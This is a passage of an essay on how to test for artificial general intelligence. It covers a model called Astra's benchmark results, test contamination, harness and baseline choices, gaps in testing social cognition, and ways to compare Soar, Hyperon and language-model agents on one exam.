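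Astra's best result was on ARC-AGI-3, where it scored 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the harness. With its reasoning preserved, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It also scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and between 41% and 73% on four tests of computer use and other work by agents. These results are impressive on several parts of general intelligence, but none of the tests has an agreed score at which a system counts as an AGI. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and the games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world.

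Other abilities remained untested. The AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, and for the Lovelace Test, which requires a system to create something that its designers cannot explain from its design. Some other proposals do not suit a model that exists only as software. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's Coffee Test requires a machine to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, so somebody would first have to connect Astra to a robot.

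The AGI Society did not credit Astra with OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, because a more capable internal model generated the proof and Astra then helped to formalise and check it. OpenAI disclosed the work within days of the AGI claims. The society was right, and claims about an architecture should be judged just as strictly. If one Soar agent can fly and another can learn solitaire, that does not show that a single agent can do both.

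In one proposal from the AGI Society's comparison, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, listed ten very different tasks and said that completing at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Setting this pass mark in advance prevents either side from choosing the standard after seeing the scores. But the society concludes that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI", and several problems make such a test difficult to establish.

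### Questions the system has already met

A test score means little if the system trained on the answers. Suppose a model has seen 40 of a test's 100 questions, answers all of those correctly, and gets half of the other 60 right. It scores 70, but it would score 50 on new questions of the same kind. Many of the best existing tests are fully public, which is one reason Burnell and colleagues consider them inadequate and want private ones.

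Private questions do not stay private forever, because testing a commercial model usually means sending them to the company that runs it. *How to test for artificial general intelligence* proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" that has no fixed set of questions. A judge designs any task and does not reveal it beforehand to the machine or the human participant. However, two judges may set tasks of very different difficulty, so scores from different occasions would be hard to compare.

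Hand-built systems can also be contaminated, because the person who writes the rules may have seen the test. A rule written for a particular puzzle contaminates the result as much as a memorised answer does. With a learned model, the contamination may come from the harness or the instructions. In October, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that independent researchers and benchmark creators had warned that Astra's record scores depended on heavy prompt optimisation. This does not explain the ARC-AGI-3 result well, since the adapter contained no hints about the games, but it is fair to ask whether prompt optimisation explains any score that a developer produces with its own set-up.

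### Whether a test measures the faculty it names

Tools can change what a task measures. A question about the date of a battle tests a person's memory in an exam hall, but it tests how well an agent searches if the agent has internet access. Burnell and colleagues use a similar example to make this point.

Psychologists can use one task to measure a broad ability because people who do well on it usually do well on related tasks, but we can't assume that machines' abilities are related in the same way. Musser notes that people with brain damage can lose the ability to speak or understand words and still do mathematics or play chess, whereas Agüera y Arcas says there is no clean separation between language and reasoning in a language model. A test that measures reasoning separately from language in people may therefore not do so in a language model. A Soar agent, by contrast, might fail a reasoning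 test only because it could not understand the question.

Reasoning poses a special problem for Burnell and colleagues because they want to measure what a system accomplishes and ignore how, but they also say that automatic pattern matching would not normally count as reasoning. A tester cannot always tell the two apart from the answers alone. The practical solution is to vary the problem, as Ullman did with false-belief stories when he made the bag of popcorn transparent. A system that relies on the familiar pattern will then answer incorrectly. Passing several such variations is good evidence of reasoning, though a system could also have learned the variations.

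### The model or the whole system

Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a result can depend on what the examiner counts as part of the system. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, with its built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose the parts and may not be able to separate them. They ask that, at a minimum, the people in the baseline have the same tools.

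ARC Prize reports both figures, one to compare models on equal terms and the other to show what each can do with its developer's own features. The foundation thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed under the standard conditions. That is debatable, because those conditions discard a model's reasoning after every move, and we would not test a person's intelligence that way.

A cognitive architecture such as Soar does nothing without knowledge, so researchers can only test an agent, which combines the two. Testing whole agents lets them give Soar and a language agent the same test, but they need ablations to measure how much the architecture contributes to the result.

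### Social cognition, the thin part of the exam

Burnell and colleagues list social cognition, metacognition, attention and learning as faculties with large gaps in testing. They define social cognition as interpreting social information and responding appropriately. The tests that are easy to write cover interpretation. The language models that beat people on tests of emotional intelligence did so by choosing among written answers, and in Juneja's simulated house some models could describe what their partners knew but still failed to act on it.

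In the invented profile, the 57% for social cognition could be the average of two tasks, with the agent outperforming 95% of adults at naming emotions but only 19% at coordinating with a partner who has different information. Somebody choosing an agent to run a hospital ward would want to see the 19%. Testing coordination properly means watching an agent deal with other people or agents for some time, which is slow and expensive, and there may be no single right response to mark it against.

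The taxonomy covers emotion even less thoroughly. It includes expressing emotion through tone of voice, but has no faculty for having states that function as emotions. This is consistent with Burnell and colleagues ignoring mechanisms. If LIDA's fear or MicroPsi's modulators are useful, they should improve attention or planning, and an architecture gets no credit just for having an emotion module.

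### Which people count as the baseline

The human baseline differs from test to test. Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult. Burnell and colleagues want a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The human averages in the emotional intelligence tests came mostly from students.

ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, whom it did not select for skill at puzzles. Its baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by only those who completed it. Suppose ten people try a level and five finish, taking 20, 24, 30, 36 and 50 actions. The baseline is 30, so an AI that takes 30 actions only equals it, despite doing better than the two people who took more actions and the five who gave up. This baseline sets a higher bar for the AI than one that included everyone who tried. The people tested also had no scratch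 pad and could not run code, which matters when comparing them with an agent that can.

The requirement to beat the median on all ten faculties has a different problem, because most people would fail it. Half of all adults are below the median on any one faculty. If the faculties were unrelated, only one adult in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. People who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, so the real share must be larger, but it is still well under half. A machine that fails this test may therefore be as general as most people. A better test is whether any of its ten scores is lower than almost everybody's, since people rarely have such a gap.

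### One exam for Soar, Hyperon and a language agent

Whether an exam is fair depends on its purpose. Testing all three agents as they are shows which is most capable today, but finding out which architecture is best requires equalising their knowledge first.

Checklists like the Newell Test and Laird's grades serve neither purpose well, because they are used to rate a theory or a family of agents, usually by the people who built it. Adapted intelligence tests would disadvantage Soar in every domain with written questions, since even its agent Rosie understands only restricted English. Hyperon's agent Max could take them, but its conversation runs on a large language model, so its score would mostly reflect that model.

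Games like those in ARC-AGI-3 are the fairest test available now. Any agent that can read a grid and choose from a list of actions can play without using language, and the score measures how much experience the agent needs, regardless of its hardware or the theory of mind behind its design. Soar already has a system for handling two-dimensional images. The games could measure how far Soar and Hyperon are behind the best language agents, but they would not distinguish between those agents, which already score close to 100%. The games also involve no other people and very little everyday knowledge.

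The Anytime Universal Intelligence Test, an older proposal by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe that the AGI Society lists, would in principle suit these agents even better. A program generates its interactive environments, so builders cannot prepare for a particular one. They designed the test for agents of different ability and speed, which matters when one agent decides in 50 milliseconds and another takes a minute. It would also suit the logic that Hyperon shares with NARS, which is meant to give its best answer whenever time runs out. However, the environments are abstract, so doing well in them would not show that an agent could run a shop.

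The Turing-AGI Test covers shops and anything else a judge can think of. It would be a good way to find the most capable of the three agents if the same judges gave them all the same unseen tasks. The language agent would very probably win because of its knowledge.

To compare the three architectures, researchers could connect each to the same language model, with the same tools and budget, and also test the model alone. Soar's tidying robot and Hyperon's OmegaClaw already work with language models. Suppose the model alone scored 50, the language agent 62, the Soar agent 58 and the Hyperon agent 51. The Hyperon agent would be only 11 points behind the winner, but its architecture would have added just one point to the model's score. The tasks would have to be new to both the model and the agents' builders. An ablation, in which parts of each agent are removed in turn, would show which parts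 accounted for the difference.

A version of Juneja's simulated house could test social ability. Each agent would be paired with the same partner, given private information and allowed a few messages in a simple format that a Soar agent could read. The examiner would check whether the pair finished the job, not how well they wrote. To test emotion, the examiner could introduce a threat partway through a long task, such as a battery that drains faster than expected, and see whether the agent notices, changes its priorities in time and later returns to the job. The designers of LIDA and MicroPsi would expect emotion to help with this, but a language agent without an emotion module could attempt it too.
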